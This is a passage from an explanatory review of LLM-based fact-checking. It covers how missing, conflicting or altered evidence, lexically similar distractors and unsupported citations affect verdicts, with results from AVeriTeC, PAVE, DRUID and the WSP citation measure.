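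A model may also use a lack of evidence as a shortcut to a verdict. Most AVeriTeC claims are false, so a model that answers "refuted" whenever the evidence is weak will often match the label. It will do so for the shark claim, for example, without finding anything about squalene. It would also reject true claims about obscure subjects, whose evidence is the most likely to be missing from the store.

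Checking each part of a claim separately can make gaps in the evidence easier to detect. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) applies this method to scientific claims. Its system divides a claim into the smallest conditions that must hold, uses an NLI model to compare each condition with the evidence, and then decides whether to support the claim, refute it or abstain. For the Acme claim, if the country passage were missing, the condition that Alder is in France would have no support, even if the system had confirmed who founded the company and where she was born.

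Abdaljalil and colleagues tested the method with six language models on SciFact and PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. When the models had to answer every question, their accuracy differed only modestly. Letting them abstain did much more to control errors than switching models did. The researchers conclude that deciding when the evidence is sufficient matters more than choosing the best model. Their method still depends on how completely the system lists the conditions. If the system shortens "heavily revised" to "revised", the list omits the part of the claim that lacks evidence.

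## Irrelevant and conflicting evidence

A selection that contains all the necessary evidence can still lead to a wrong verdict if it also contains misleading text. Four kinds of text cause most of these errors, and each enters the selection for a different reason. A search for evidence about the 2020 claim that the USA had reduced its greenhouse gas emissions could return all four.

Unrelated text usually gets in because the selector returns a fixed number of sentences, such as five, even when only one is useful. If unrelated text replaces the evidence, the likely error is a wrong NEI, as with any missing evidence. If the evidence is also selected, the verifier only has to ignore the unrelated text.

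A distractor for this claim might be a sentence about a government promise to cut emissions. Selectors pick distractors because they choose sentences by their resemblance to the claim. A larger store holds more near matches, which can make a system give another verdict when NEI is correct. The promise can be mistaken for support, while a figure that measures something else can be mistaken for refutation. Usmanova and colleagues give the example of a claim that a vaccine candidate reduced symptomatic COVID-19 by 90%. The retrieved snippet gives 70%, a result from a different arm of the trial.

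A false or outdated source can still be relevant to the claim. An article from 2017 might correctly report that emissions were still falling, and a blog might get the figures wrong. Either can rank highly because relevance scores do not measure whether a text is true or current. The verifier can interpret such a source correctly and still return the wrong verdict, with a citation that seems to justify it.

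Reliable sources can also disagree because they cover different years or measure different things. For example, total US emissions fell between 2007 and 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions rose in 2018. If the selector keeps only one side, the verifier will probably return "supported" or "refuted" based on evidence that looks complete. Keeping both sides prevents this error only if the verifier detects the conflict.

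Better ranking can remove unrelated text and distractors. It does not reliably remove a false source, which may be the most relevant text in the store, and it should not remove one side of a real disagreement.

### When evidence lowers accuracy

Usmanova and colleagues ran two Llama 3.1 models with the same prompt, once with only the claim and once with evidence from a BM25 search. The evidence raised accuracy on three datasets by 0.3 to 21.6 percentage points. On ClimateCheck, which pairs social-media posts about the climate with scientific abstracts, it lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 28.2% for the smaller model and from 53.9% to 34.5% for the larger one. Retrieved evidence again lowered scores when they repeated the comparison with a leading commercial model.

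The search mostly returned irrelevant abstracts, and its first five results contained only 6.5% of the relevant ones in a store of 394,269. Usmanova and colleagues conclude that poor evidence misled the models, but two other things probably contributed to the drop in accuracy. Abstaining is sensible when the abstracts are irrelevant, yet the scoring counts it as an error whenever the label is "supported" or "refuted". The posts' wording also reveals many of the labels, since a classifier given no evidence reached 61.8%. Some of the accuracy that was lost may therefore have come from guessing labels from the wording.

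### Why rankers prefer distractors

A passage that repeats a claim matches it very well, even if the passage gives no reason to believe the claim. Embeddings do not remove this problem, because shared wording can distort the similarity between them too, according to *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026).

Hagström, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities*, tested whether language models that rerank search results make the same mistake. The final version, in FEVER's *The Eighth Fact Extraction and VERification Workshop* (2025), has "Fooled" in the title instead of "Steered". They compared six re-rankers with BM25 on three datasets:

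- Natural Questions (NQ) has 3,759 search-engine questions, with an average of 16 Wikipedia passages to choose from.
- LitQA2 has 124 questions about biomedical papers, with an average of 145 passages.
- DRUID has 875 claims that fact-checkers had examined, with an average of four web passages. A passage counts as correct if it contains enough information to support or refute the claim.

The table shows how often each method put a correct passage first.

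| Correct passage ranked first (%) | NQ | LitQA2 | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 46 | 67 | 66 |
| Cohere | 65 | 76 | 68 |
| BGE | 68 | 78 | 73 |
| Jina turbo | 56 | 61 | 69 |
| Jina base | 68 | 65 | 65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83 | 51 | 72 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 50 | 73 |

On NQ, every re-ranker beat BM25 word matching, GPT-4o by 39 points. On DRUID, the only fact-checking dataset in the study, the best re-ranker beat BM25 by seven points and one did slightly worse than BM25. All six re-rankers also agreed with BM25's scores on DRUID more often than with the human annotations, by 10 to 21 points. The GPT-4o models did poorly on LitQA2, which Hagström and colleagues attribute to limits on input length.

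To find out where the errors came from, the researchers measured how far the evidence stands out from the other passages:

*D* = highest BM25 score of any correct passage − highest BM25 score of any other passage

When *D* is negative, a distractor shares more of the claim's wording than any of the evidence does. *D* was below −0.5 for a fifth of the DRUID claims. BM25 necessarily fails on all of these, and the re-rankers put a correct passage first for only 10% to 34% of them. On the remaining claims, the re-rankers succeeded 77% to 85% of the time, and BM25 succeeded 83% of the time. The re-rankers' advantage therefore comes almost entirely from claims on which word matching fails. About half of DRUID's passages are correct overall, so picking one at random might have worked better than the re-rankers on these claims, unless they have unusually few correct passages.

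One DRUID claim is that WikiLeaks has published the first list of "black money" holders in Swiss banks. One of the claim's passages is a news report that Germany will share a second list of Indians with black money in Swiss banks. The report contains nearly all the claim's words, but it does not show whether WikiLeaks published anything. Hagström and colleagues suggest that popular claims like this one have many such passages because people have discussed them so often online.

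Adding page titles to the passages helped most re-rankers on NQ, but raised results on DRUID by no more than four points, probably because web pages often have poor titles or none. Changing the prompt helped more. The original prompt gave the re-rankers only the claim. When the researchers instead asked whether the claim was accurate and named the person who made it, GPT-4o rose from 73% to 83% and GPT-4o mini from 72% to 79%. The original prompt was therefore part of the problem, because a re-ranker given only a claim can reasonably choose a passage that repeats it, even though the passage does little to show whether the claim is true.

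DRUID may exaggerate the problem somewhat. Its passages were collected with Cohere's re-ranker, which had already removed the ones easiest to reject. A passage that supplies one step of a longer chain of evidence also counts as incorrect, because it is not sufficient alone.

### Changing the evidence but not the claim

In studies of retrieved evidence, the effect of bad evidence is hard to separate from the difficulty of the claim. Two experiments from 2026 avoid this problem by keeping the claim fixed and changing the evidence.

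Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, give verdicts on 190 claims in each of English, German, Greek and Romanian. The evidence for each claim was the fact-checking article about it, from which a language model had removed any sentence that gave away the verdict. Shah then damaged the articles by deleting sentences at random, deleting those most similar to the claim, replacing sentences with unrelated ones, or changing details in the sentences most similar to the claim. Each method affected 40% or 70% of the targeted sentences.

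Altering details in the evidence lowered accuracy the most. In English, Llama's accuracy fell from 80.0% with the intact article to 22.1% when Shah altered 40% of the targeted sentences, and to 16.8% at 70%. Deleting 40% of the most similar sentences lowered it to 55.8%. In German, the same model scored 70.5% with intact evidence, 49.5% with 40% random deletions and 30.5% with 40% altered sentences. With 40% unrelated text, which replaced some of the original article, its accuracy fell only to 66.8%.

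Language also made a large difference when the evidence was intact. Llama scored 24.7% in Greek and 17.9% in Romanian, and translating the claims into English raised its scores to 64.2% and 50.5%. Without translation, Qwen scored higher than Llama in both languages, at 46.8% and 34.2%, but it gained less from translation.

These percentages seem to show how often the model answered "refuted", whether or not that was correct. Shah describes scoring only claims labelled "refuted", but the figures correspond to whole numbers out of all 190 claims. In German, 70.5% would be 134 correct verdicts, although only 109 claims have that label. This matters little in English, where 181 of the 190 claims are refuted. A model that abstains when the decisive sentence is deleted also counts as wrong, so some of the answers marked wrong in the deleted-text results are sensible.

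Explanation ratings were a weaker sign of altered evidence than verdict accuracy was. One of the language models that Shah used as judges rated Llama's English answers at 19 out of 25 with intact evidence and 15.5 with the most heavily altered evidence, while accuracy fell by nearly four-fifths. The judge saw the same altered article as Llama, so it could still give a good rating to an explanation that followed the article faithfully.

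Unlike Shah's experiment, PAVE (Prior-Aware Verifier Evaluation), from *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, first asks a model for repeated verdicts without evidence and counts it as confident if they all match. PAVE then gives the model misleading evidence for claims it judged correctly and accurate evidence for claims it judged wrongly. GPT-4o wrote the misleading versions by swapping key names and other details or by contradicting the original text more broadly. The claims come from PolitiFact, Snopes and QuanTemp, a dataset of numerical claims, and have only two possible verdicts.

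The first two columns of figures in the table below are shares of all claims. The last two cover only claims on which the model was confident. They show the share of correct verdicts that misleading evidence overturned and the share of wrong verdicts that accurate evidence corrected.

| Model (%) | Correct without evidence | Still correct after misleading evidence | Confident and right, then misled | Confident and wrong, then corrected |
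|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 64 | 45 | 28 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60 | 33 | 44 | 44 |
| Phi-4 | 42 | 21 | 51 | 43 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88 | 45 | 49 | 30 |
| Mistral-7B | 15 | 9 | 28 | 26 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64 | 25 | 60 | 25 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61 | 19 | 70 | 31 |

Qwen3-32B had by far the best accuracy without evidence, but misleading evidence lowered it by 43 points, to the same level as DeepSeek-v3, which lost 19. DeepSeek-v3 was the only model for which accurate evidence corrected wrong verdicts more often than misleading evidence overturned correct ones, at least on claims where it was confident. Mistral-7B was also hard to mislead, but this means little because its accuracy without evidence was already far below chance.

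Larger models may do better. Within the Llama 3 family, the balance between being corrected and being misled improved with size, and the 70-billion-parameter version was clearly the best. The seven models in the table are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their percentages are a poor guide to how the best current systems perform.

Whether a verifier should resist misleading evidence depends on its task. If the task is to report what the evidence establishes, as in NLI, it is correct to change the verdict when the evidence changes. PAVE counts such a change as a failure because it measures whether the verdict is true. But a verifier that relies on its memory over the evidence will also do so when its memory is wrong.

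PAVE also shows that models that resist misleading evidence can resist accurate evidence too. It started with 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025, after the models' training data ended, and kept those that the models judged wrongly without evidence. When given accurate evidence, Llama 3 8B corrected 97% of its verdicts, Qwen3-32B 89%, DeepSeek-v3 57% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 26%. Llama 3 8B, the easiest model to mislead, was thus also the most likely to accept accurate evidence. Every claim in this test was true, so a model that believes whatever it is given would do very well.

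### Conflict as a verdict of its own

PAVE gives the verifier one version of the evidence at a time and leaves out disagreements between retrieved sources. AVeriTeC includes these disagreements under its label for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking, but systems have rarely earned points on claims with that label. The table shows AVeriTeC scores from the 2025 competition for each correct label, as reported by Akhtar and colleagues. A system earns a point only if it gives the right verdict and finds enough of the reference evidence.

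| Entry | Supported | Refuted | NEI | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU AIC | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| HUMANE | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yellow Flash | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| FZIGOT | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| EFC | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Checkmate | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| OldJoe | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The winning system scored 0.10 on NEI claims, and all other scores on NEI and conflicting claims were lower. The test set had about 17 conflicting claims and 42 NEI claims, so a score of 0.06 on conflicting claims corresponds to one claim, and 0.10 on NEI claims corresponds to about four.

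This rarity is part of the explanation. Some teams left the two labels out of their systems' predictions, which lowers a system's score by almost nothing when 94% of the claims have another label, and a system that favours "refuted" gains more than it loses. FZIGOT's system responds to NEI by writing more questions and searching again, so it returns that verdict only after several failed attempts. EFC's system uses the similarity between the claim and the evidence to identify both labels, without a language model. Similarity is poorly suited to this, because two sentences that contradict each other about US emissions can be equally similar to the claim.

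Systems also failed to recognise conflict in the evidence they had retrieved. In the competition's human evaluation, raters read a system's retrieved evidence and chose their own verdict. When raters found the evidence conflicting, the system had answered "refuted" 65% of the time, "supported" 24% and "conflicting" only 6%. When they found it insufficient, the system had agreed 24% of the time. The percentages suggest that the conflicting group had only about 17 cases. Still, missing evidence cannot explain these errors, because the raters and the systems had the same text.

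The label is also hard to define. Usmanova and colleagues point out that it combines two decisions, whether sources contradict each other and whether a claim uses true facts selectively. The emissions claim mainly uses facts selectively. Nobody disputes that emissions fell until 2017, so a verifier looking for contradictory sentences might not find any. In Usmanova and colleagues' tests, no model's F1 for this label on AVeriTeC reached 0.18. The most debatable errors involved false claims with partial support, which people could reasonably call either refuted or conflicting.

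### How a short selection hides one side

A selector that scores sentences separately can remove a disagreement before the evidence reaches the verifier. Suppose eight pages each have a sentence about the fall in US emissions that scores 0.9 for relevance, while one page has a sentence about the rise in 2018 that scores 0.8. A system that keeps the top five sentences will keep five about the fall and drop the one about the rise. The result looks like agreement among five sources, even if all eight pages copied the same press release. Searching with the negated claim can retrieve opposing evidence, but a final ranking by similarity to the original claim may remove it again.

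Kumar, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Opinion Matters*, object to systems that keep only the few pieces of evidence with the highest attention scores, because this can discard useful information when sources conflict. Their alternative has three steps:

1. A language model classifies every piece of evidence as supporting or refuting the claim.
2. The same model writes one justification from the supporting group and another from the refuting group.
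3. A smaller model, trained for the purpose, reads the claim with both justifications and gives the verdict.

The best version of the new method had a macro-F1 (the average F1 across the labels) of 0.88 on RAW-FC, which has three verdict labels. The best earlier system had 0.61, and language models that Kumar and colleagues trained on the unsorted evidence reached 0.66. The new method scored 0.54 on LIAR-RAW, which has six labels, compared with 0.42 for the best earlier system. Removing either justification made the results worse, so the verdict model used both.

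The test set for RAW-FC has only 200 claims. The method also has a weakness when the evidence is one-sided. If no evidence supports a claim, or none refutes it, the language model writes the missing justification from its own knowledge. The verdict model then receives two sides even if the sources presented only one. This may help it choose the right label, but a reader could easily mistake the invented side for evidence of a real dispute.

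*Contradiction to Consensus* keeps the sources separate instead. Its system collects evidence from Wikipedia, PubMed (a database of biomedical research) and Google, and uses a language model to produce a verdict from each collection. It then compares the model's confidence across the three sources, measured by the probability the model assigned to its chosen label. A wide spread in confidence serves as a warning to the user, even if all three verdicts agree.

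Confidence is useful only when shown with the verdict. If evidence from Wikipedia leads to "supported" and evidence from Google to "refuted", each with 90% confidence, the spread in confidence is zero even though the verdicts conflict. A wide spread may only mean that PubMed has nothing on a political claim. Showing each source's verdict, its confidence and the sentences behind it would let a reader distinguish these cases.

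Combining evidence from Google, Wikipedia and PubMed into one pool had mixed effects on accuracy. On AVeriTeC, the pool raised accuracy by 2 to 13 percentage points over Google alone for three of five language models and made almost no difference for the other two. On LIAR, a set of political claims, it lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 points for all five. Wikipedia and PubMed did badly on those claims when used alone, so the pool probably diluted the better evidence from Google.

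### Weighting sources by reliability

One response to poor sources is to rank them lower. A simple version multiplies two scores:

priority = relevance × reliability

Suppose an anonymous blog scores 0.9 for relevance and 0.3 for reliability, while an official emissions report scores 0.6 for relevance and 0.9 for reliability. The blog ranks first on relevance alone, but if the two scores are multiplied, the report ranks first, by 0.54 to 0.27.

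The experiments with altered evidence are a good reason to consider where a text came from. A carefully altered text contains few signs that it is false, so its source may be the best clue. Verifiers seem to make little use of the source on their own. *Contradiction to Consensus* cites 2024 research by Wan and colleagues, which found that language models with retrieved evidence often put relevance ahead of credibility, unlike human readers.

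The objection to weighting is that it moves part of the decision into the selector. If the system drops everything below 0.3, it removes the blog, and the verifier receives no sign that anyone disagreed with the official report. When two sound sources disagree, a small difference in their reliability scores could turn a conflicting verdict into a confident "supported". The user would see only evidence that agrees and couldn't tell that the selector had removed the opposing source.

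A fixed score for each publisher also does not reflect that a source's usefulness depends on the claim being checked. For the letter from Sean Connery to Steve Jobs, the most useful page is the satirical article in which it first appeared, because it shows where the letter came from. A filter that penalises satire would discard that article. And official sources can be wrong or out of date on a particular point.

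Leaving the judgement to the verifier keeps the disagreement visible, but the results so far are erratic. PAVE tested two prompts, one asking models to assess the reliability of the evidence before answering and the other asking them to reason through any differences between the evidence and their own knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 18% across accurate and misleading evidence with the first prompt and 62% with the second, while Qwen3-32B averaged 54% and 21%. The paper's own method, which compares how consistent the verdicts are with and without evidence, was steadier but scored only 57% to 63% across six models, where guessing between two verdicts would give 50%.

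A selector can make the verifier's task easier by keeping the strongest sentence from each side, counting copies of one report as a single source, and passing on the publisher and date with every sentence. Dates are the simplest case because using them doesn't require judging who is trustworthy. For example, a verifier given the date of a 2017 article can avoid treating it as proof of what happened to emissions in 2018.

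## Correct verdicts whose cited evidence does not support them

A system can cite misleading evidence and still reach the correct verdict. For example, it could correctly label the Rodney King claim "supported" but cite the sentence about Cook County, Illinois, the second most populous county in the USA. A reader who checked the citation would find nothing about the riots or Los Angeles.

Accuracy does not show whether the cited evidence supports a verdict, because it only compares the system's label with the annotators' label. With only three or four possible labels, a system can reach the right one through facts memorized in training, the wording of the claim, a bias toward "refuted", or a passage it read but did not cite. Scores that also check the evidence, such as the FEVER score, catch some of these cases, but only where annotators recorded the correct evidence.

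Pavlíček and colleagues gave four systems only passages written for other claims, so many of the systems' correct verdicts were probably unsupported by those passages. Of the 127 decided verdicts, 91 matched the reference label, and the share ranged from 63% to 81% across the systems. A few of the passages may have been relevant by chance. In an earlier test, the researchers read the findings behind three verdicts in which their multi-role procedure had corrected a single model's mistake. The reasoning was unsound in two of them.

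### Four ways a citation can fail

In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) use "warrant", a term from argumentation theory, for the text that a system cites for a verdict. Apart from garbled text or text that can't be located, they distinguish four ways a warrant can fail to justify a "supported" verdict. The same failures can occur with "refuted" verdicts.

The cited evidence may be about the wrong entity. Pavlíček and colleagues paired claims with unrelated passages, including the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. One passage traced a different news story to a prank website called React 365, which has only the number in common with the claim. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, which filled every role in the procedure, quoted the passage, accepted it as proof that the claim came from a prank website and answered "refuted". Even if that label is correct, the quotation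 does not support it, because it is about another statement. A larger Qwen model in the checking role rejected the same quotation.

A warrant can also name the right entity but give the wrong predicate, meaning a different property, relation, action, quantity or date. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) gives an example from a court filing. The filing's citation to *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* is correct and the case is real, but the holding it quotes, about a "nondelegable duty", does not appear in the opinion. The idea resembles principles discussed in the Zubulake decisions, so a lawyer might accept it without checking the opinion. According to the paper, this kind of error is harder to detect than a citation of a nonexistent case.

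In the third type, the cited evidence combines facts about different events or people. Suppose a claim describes a flood in Lyon in May 2021, and the system cites one article about a flood in Lyon in 2018 and another about a flood in Lille in May 2021. Each part of the claim has a source, but neither article describes that flood. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) found the same pattern in text written by language models, which can combine true facts about different people with the same name into a false paragraph. Metrics that check each fact separately overrate such paragraphs. When Chiang and Lee corrected one of these metrics for ambiguous names, the scores of four open models fell by more than 10%.

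Finally, omitted context can undermine an otherwise sound inference from the evidence to the claim. *Beware of deception* (2023) gives the example of a claim that electronic gadgets are mandatory for an e-census in 2023. The claim leaves out that the government will provide the gadgets. A notice that the gadgets are mandatory would entail the claim without correcting the false impression that people have to buy them.

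Whether "supported" is the correct label here depends on the dataset. AVeriTeC has a label for misleading omissions, but FEVER does not. The instructions for the language-model judges in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) also require the label "conflicting" for such omissions. Their example is a claim that a statistic is at an all-time low, which omits that it dips in the same season every year.

### Measuring the support behind a verdict

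Dey and Collomosse measure the problem with the Warranted Supports Proportion (WSP):

WSP = "supported" verdicts whose cited text entails the claim ÷ all "supported" verdicts

The NLI model DeBERTa checks whether the cited text entails the claim. A "supported" verdict without a usable citation counts as a failure. WSP therefore applies the strict definition of sufficiency to the cited text alone, regardless of the quality of the other evidence.

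The study tested three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Llama3.1-8B and Gemma2-9B, on four datasets. Each claim came with one annotated piece of evidence in FEVER and SciFact, but with several retrieved documents in 5PILS and DP, so in those two datasets a model could combine facts from different events. Accuracy in this study measures only whether the model separated supported claims from all others.

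Under direct prompting, the model gives a verdict and a citation in a single response. Gemma2-9B reached 88.7% accuracy on FEVER this way, but a WSP of only 49.7%. Llama3.1-8B, also with direct prompting, reached 67.4% accuracy and a WSP of 29.7%. Accuracy and WSP have different denominators, so the difference between them is not the share of correct verdicts with bad citations.

### What splitting a claim loses

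One way to make a citation easier to check is to split the claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and find evidence for each part. In the method Dey and Collomosse tested, the model identifies which of the six questions apply to the claim. It then copies a span of text from each document that supports or contradicts each part. If the spans cover all the parts and no contradiction outweighs them, the verdict is "supported".

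Splitting a claim removes context from its parts. For the flood claim, "in Lyon" and "May 2021" are easy to match, but the matches are useful only if both refer to the same flood. The method can also fail on short claims, because a single sentence may support the whole claim without containing a separate span for every question, and a part without a span can prevent a correct verdict. The largest loss was on FEVER, where splitting lowered Gemma2-9B's accuracy by 27.6 percentage points.

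Dey and Collomosse's remedy, SIFT, adds a step in which the model compares the evidence with the whole claim again. If it finds a span that explicitly supports the full claim, the verdict becomes "supported". If it finds one that contradicts a claim already labelled "supported", the verdict becomes "refuted". Either span must appear word for word in the evidence. Otherwise the first verdict stands, so a claim pieced together from separate facts can still keep its "supported" verdict if nothing in the evidence contradicts it.

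The table shows the results for direct prompting, splitting alone and splitting followed by re-scoring.

| Dataset and model (%) | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, split | Accuracy, re-scored | WSP, direct | WSP, split | WSP, re-scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, Qwen3-4B | 88.2 | 64.6 | 84.5 | 68.7 | 56.1 | 72.6 |
| FEVER, Llama3.1-8B | 81.7 | 69.0 | 74.7 | 47.8 | 59.5 | 62.7 |
| FEVER, Gemma2-9B | 88.7 | 61.1 | 78.7 | 49.7 | 50.5 | 59.3 |
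| SciFact, Qwen3-4B | 69.7 | 71.3 | 75.5 | 48.1 | 43.9 | 48.3 |
| SciFact, Llama3.1-8B | 67.6 | 56.4 | 56.9 | 29.9 | 55.6 | 54.8 |
| SciFact, Gemma2-9B | 76.1 | 68.6 | 77.7 | 40.0 | 40.9 | 44.6 |
| 5PILS, Qwen3-4B | 71.8 | 71.1 | 74.3 | 50.2 | 54.4 | 55.8 |
| 5PILS, Llama3.1-8B | 76.4 | 69.3 | 70.5 | 34.9 | 66.4 | 66.9 |
| 5PILS, Gemma2-9B | 74.8 | 66.2 | 69.9 | 44.8 | 58.7 | 56.3 |
| DP, Qwen3-4B | 57.9 | 41.5 | 52.2 | 45.9 | 29.7 | 44.9 |
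| DP, Llama3.1-8B | 67.4 | 51.4 | 53.8 | 29.7 | 72.5 | 68.1 |
| DP, Gemma2-9B | 61.9 | 66.3 | 67.4 | 37.2 | 54.5 | 49.8 |

Splitting lowered accuracy in ten of the twelve cases. Across those ten, re-scoring recovered 53.2% of the lost points, not counting any gain beyond the direct result. It recovered about 77% of the loss for Qwen3-4B and 66% for Gemma2-9B, but only 21% for Llama3.1-8B.

Accuracy after re-scoring remained lower than with direct prompting in eight of the twelve cases, including all four for Llama3.1-8B. The largest gap was 13.6 points, for Llama3.1-8B on DP. In seven of these eight cases, direct prompting also had the lower WSP. Dey and Collomosse conclude that part of direct prompting's accuracy advantage came from correct labels with inadequate citations, though they acknowledge that re-scoring also missed some supported claims.

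### Other ways to split a claim

The fixed set of questions caused much of the drop in accuracy. Dey and Collomosse also tried splitting each claim into however many atomic facts it contained. This lowered accuracy by at most 7.4 points compared with direct prompting, and it raised WSP in all twelve cases. It had higher accuracy than the re-scored method in eight cases and higher WSP in nine. They kept the fixed questions because a later stage of their system needs them.

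That later stage uses rules to overturn verdicts that lack support. It reduced patchwork errors on every dataset, but errors about entities and predicates remained because the rules can only reject bad extracts, not supply the right ones.

Other studies disagree on whether splitting claims helps. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for smaller, specialised fact-checkers, at two to four times the cost. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting numerical claims into yes-or-no questions made verdicts worse, mainly because some questions led the model to details not central to the claim.

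If a long claim is checked whole, strong evidence for some parts can lead a verifier to miss a contradiction in another. *CREDENCE* (2026) avoids this by refuting the whole claim if the evidence refutes any part. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that models marked complex claims as supported on partial evidence when the splitting step left several statements together.

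Part of the disagreement may come from how systems match evidence to the parts of a claim. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 complex claims from Twitter into 1,169 smaller ones, and human annotators marked the evidence for each. One claim about the *Charlie Hebdo* attack was that four named French cartoonists were dead and the editor was critically wounded. The annotators judged the part about the editor false and the other parts true.

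Splitting a claim into parts improved verdicts substantially when each part came with its own evidence. When every part came with all the evidence for the full claim, splitting did not help and often made results worse. Mistakes about the parts carried over to the final verdict, but abstaining on a part did less damage than labelling it wrongly. The best results relied on human labels for the parts, which a working system would not have.

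In *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking*, Vinod and Erk (2026) automated the matching by comparing the embedding of each atomic fact with those of short extracts from the document. On 300 biomedical claims, the full system had an F1 of 66.7%, which fell to 60.3% without the step that splits claims into atomic facts. These results fit those of Dey and Collomosse. A system needs specific evidence for each part of a claim and also has to check that the parts belong together.

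### How reliable is the measure?

WSP depends on an NLI model, so its errors can look like errors in the fact-checker. Dey and Collomosse tested it against human labels on FEVER and SciFact. They counted a "supported" verdict as justified if the annotators had also labelled the claim "supported", because the annotated sentence was the only evidence available.

For 2,036 verdicts from the re-scored method, WSP's entailment score had an AUC of 0.92, meaning a randomly chosen justified verdict had a 92% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen unjustified one (guessing would give 50%). When the NLI model accepted a citation, humans had also labeled the verdict justified 97.8% of the time. The model accepted the citations for 79% of justified verdicts and 5.6% of unjustified ones.

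The measure was less accurate for direct prompting, where the AUC was 0.83 and the NLI model accepted only 58.5% of the justified verdicts (61.6% on FEVER alone). A system with no wrong "supported" verdicts might therefore score only about 62% on FEVER, so Gemma2-9B's 49.7% does not mean that half of its "supported" verdicts had no basis. Gemma2-9B had only the annotated sentence, so it could not have cited the wrong document. It might have quoted too little of that sentence, or the NLI model might have missed the connection, for example because the sentence began with "he" and the page title was missing.

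This difference also complicates the comparison with re-scoring. Across FEVER and SciFact, 88% of the "supported" verdicts from direct prompting had the correct label, compared with 76% after re-scoring, yet WSP was about nine points higher after re-scoring. The method joins several extracts into one text, which may be easier for the NLI model to classify as support. The two groups of verdicts also differ, partly because the researchers left out some of Llama's directly prompted verdicts that had no usable citation. Still, a higher WSP does not guarantee that a larger share of the "supported" verdicts is correct.

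Dey and Collomosse also checked the results with two other models. MiniCheck, a separately trained model for checking text against a source, ranked the results in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.89. Its scores were often lower, such as 62.5% against DeBERTa's 75.5% for Qwen3-4B's re-scored verdicts on a FEVER test set. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 100 of Qwen3-4B's citations without seeing the scores and agreed with WSP on 86% of them. Dey and Collomosse therefore recommend using WSP to compare systems under the same NLI model, not as an absolute measure.

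5PILS and DP, where models can combine evidence from different documents, had no equivalent human check. This makes the most striking result, Llama3.1-8B's 29.7% on DP, one of the least certain.

A system can also raise its WSP by answering "supported" less often, because verdicts of "refuted" and NEI do not count towards it. A system that labelled one easy claim as supported, with a good citation, and abstained on the rest would score 100%. On a DP test set of 416 claims, the re-scored version of Llama3.1-8B labelled 142 as supported and had a WSP of 67.6%. Gemma2-9B labelled 365 as supported and had a lower WSP (48.8%) but higher accuracy (67.5%, compared with 52.9%). Dey and Collomosse therefore report accuracy and WSP together.

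Even together, the two numbers miss some errors. WSP excludes the evidence behind "refuted" verdicts, which most AVeriTeC claims have, so it would not detect the React 365 error. Citations like the e-census notice also pass WSP because they entail the claim, even though they omit important context.

All the fact-checking models in the study were small. The largest, Qwen3-14B, reached 95.1% accuracy on a FEVER test set with direct prompting, but its WSP was 55.3%. Re-scoring raised the WSP to 79.1% and lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. Re-scoring improved both measures on the other three datasets. A gap between accuracy and WSP remains at 14 billion parameters, but the experiment does not show how large it would be for the leading models of late 2026.

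It is harder to identify why a citation fails than to notice that it does. *GANDR* (2026) compared an automatic audit of legal citations with the judgements of two law-trained annotators. The audit and the annotators often agreed that a claim lacked adequate support, but they chose the same one of four labels only 45.8% of the time (agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, was 0.275, where 1 is perfect). The "miscited" label was the least reliable and was correct for only 15 of the 35 citations that received it.

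### Evidence selection and generated explanations

Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, separated the verdict from its citations by giving language models the correct verdict and asking them only to explain it with numbered citations. For each of 100 political claims, the models wrote one explanation from evidence that humans had selected and another from evidence that the models had selected.

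To test an explanation's citations, the researchers removed its references to one piece of evidence and asked annotators which sentences should cite that evidence. The explanation's score is the F1 between the sentences the annotators chose and the sentences that originally cited it.

Human annotators rated GPT-4's explanations 0.63 on average with human-selected evidence and 0.74 with machine-selected evidence. For GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2, the source of the evidence made almost no difference. GPT-4's selections included 75% of the human-selected evidence, but only 40% of what GPT-4 selected matched the human selection.

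The human annotators tested only one randomly chosen piece of evidence per claim. When GPT-4 acted as the annotator and tested every piece, the explanations it had written scored 0.67 with human-selected evidence and 0.60 with machine-selected evidence. With human-selected evidence, 31% of explanations had an F1 of at least 0.6 for every piece, compared with 9% with machine-selected evidence. Explanations that met this threshold could still contain some citation errors.

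Xing and colleagues conclude that human selection is better and that the first test did not show this because it was incomplete. That explains only part of the difference, because human and automatic annotators also disagreed. When GPT-4 repeated the human annotators' task with one piece of evidence per claim, it still favoured human-selected evidence, by 0.69 to 0.62. The other five language models that served as annotators also favoured human-selected evidence for GPT-4's explanations.

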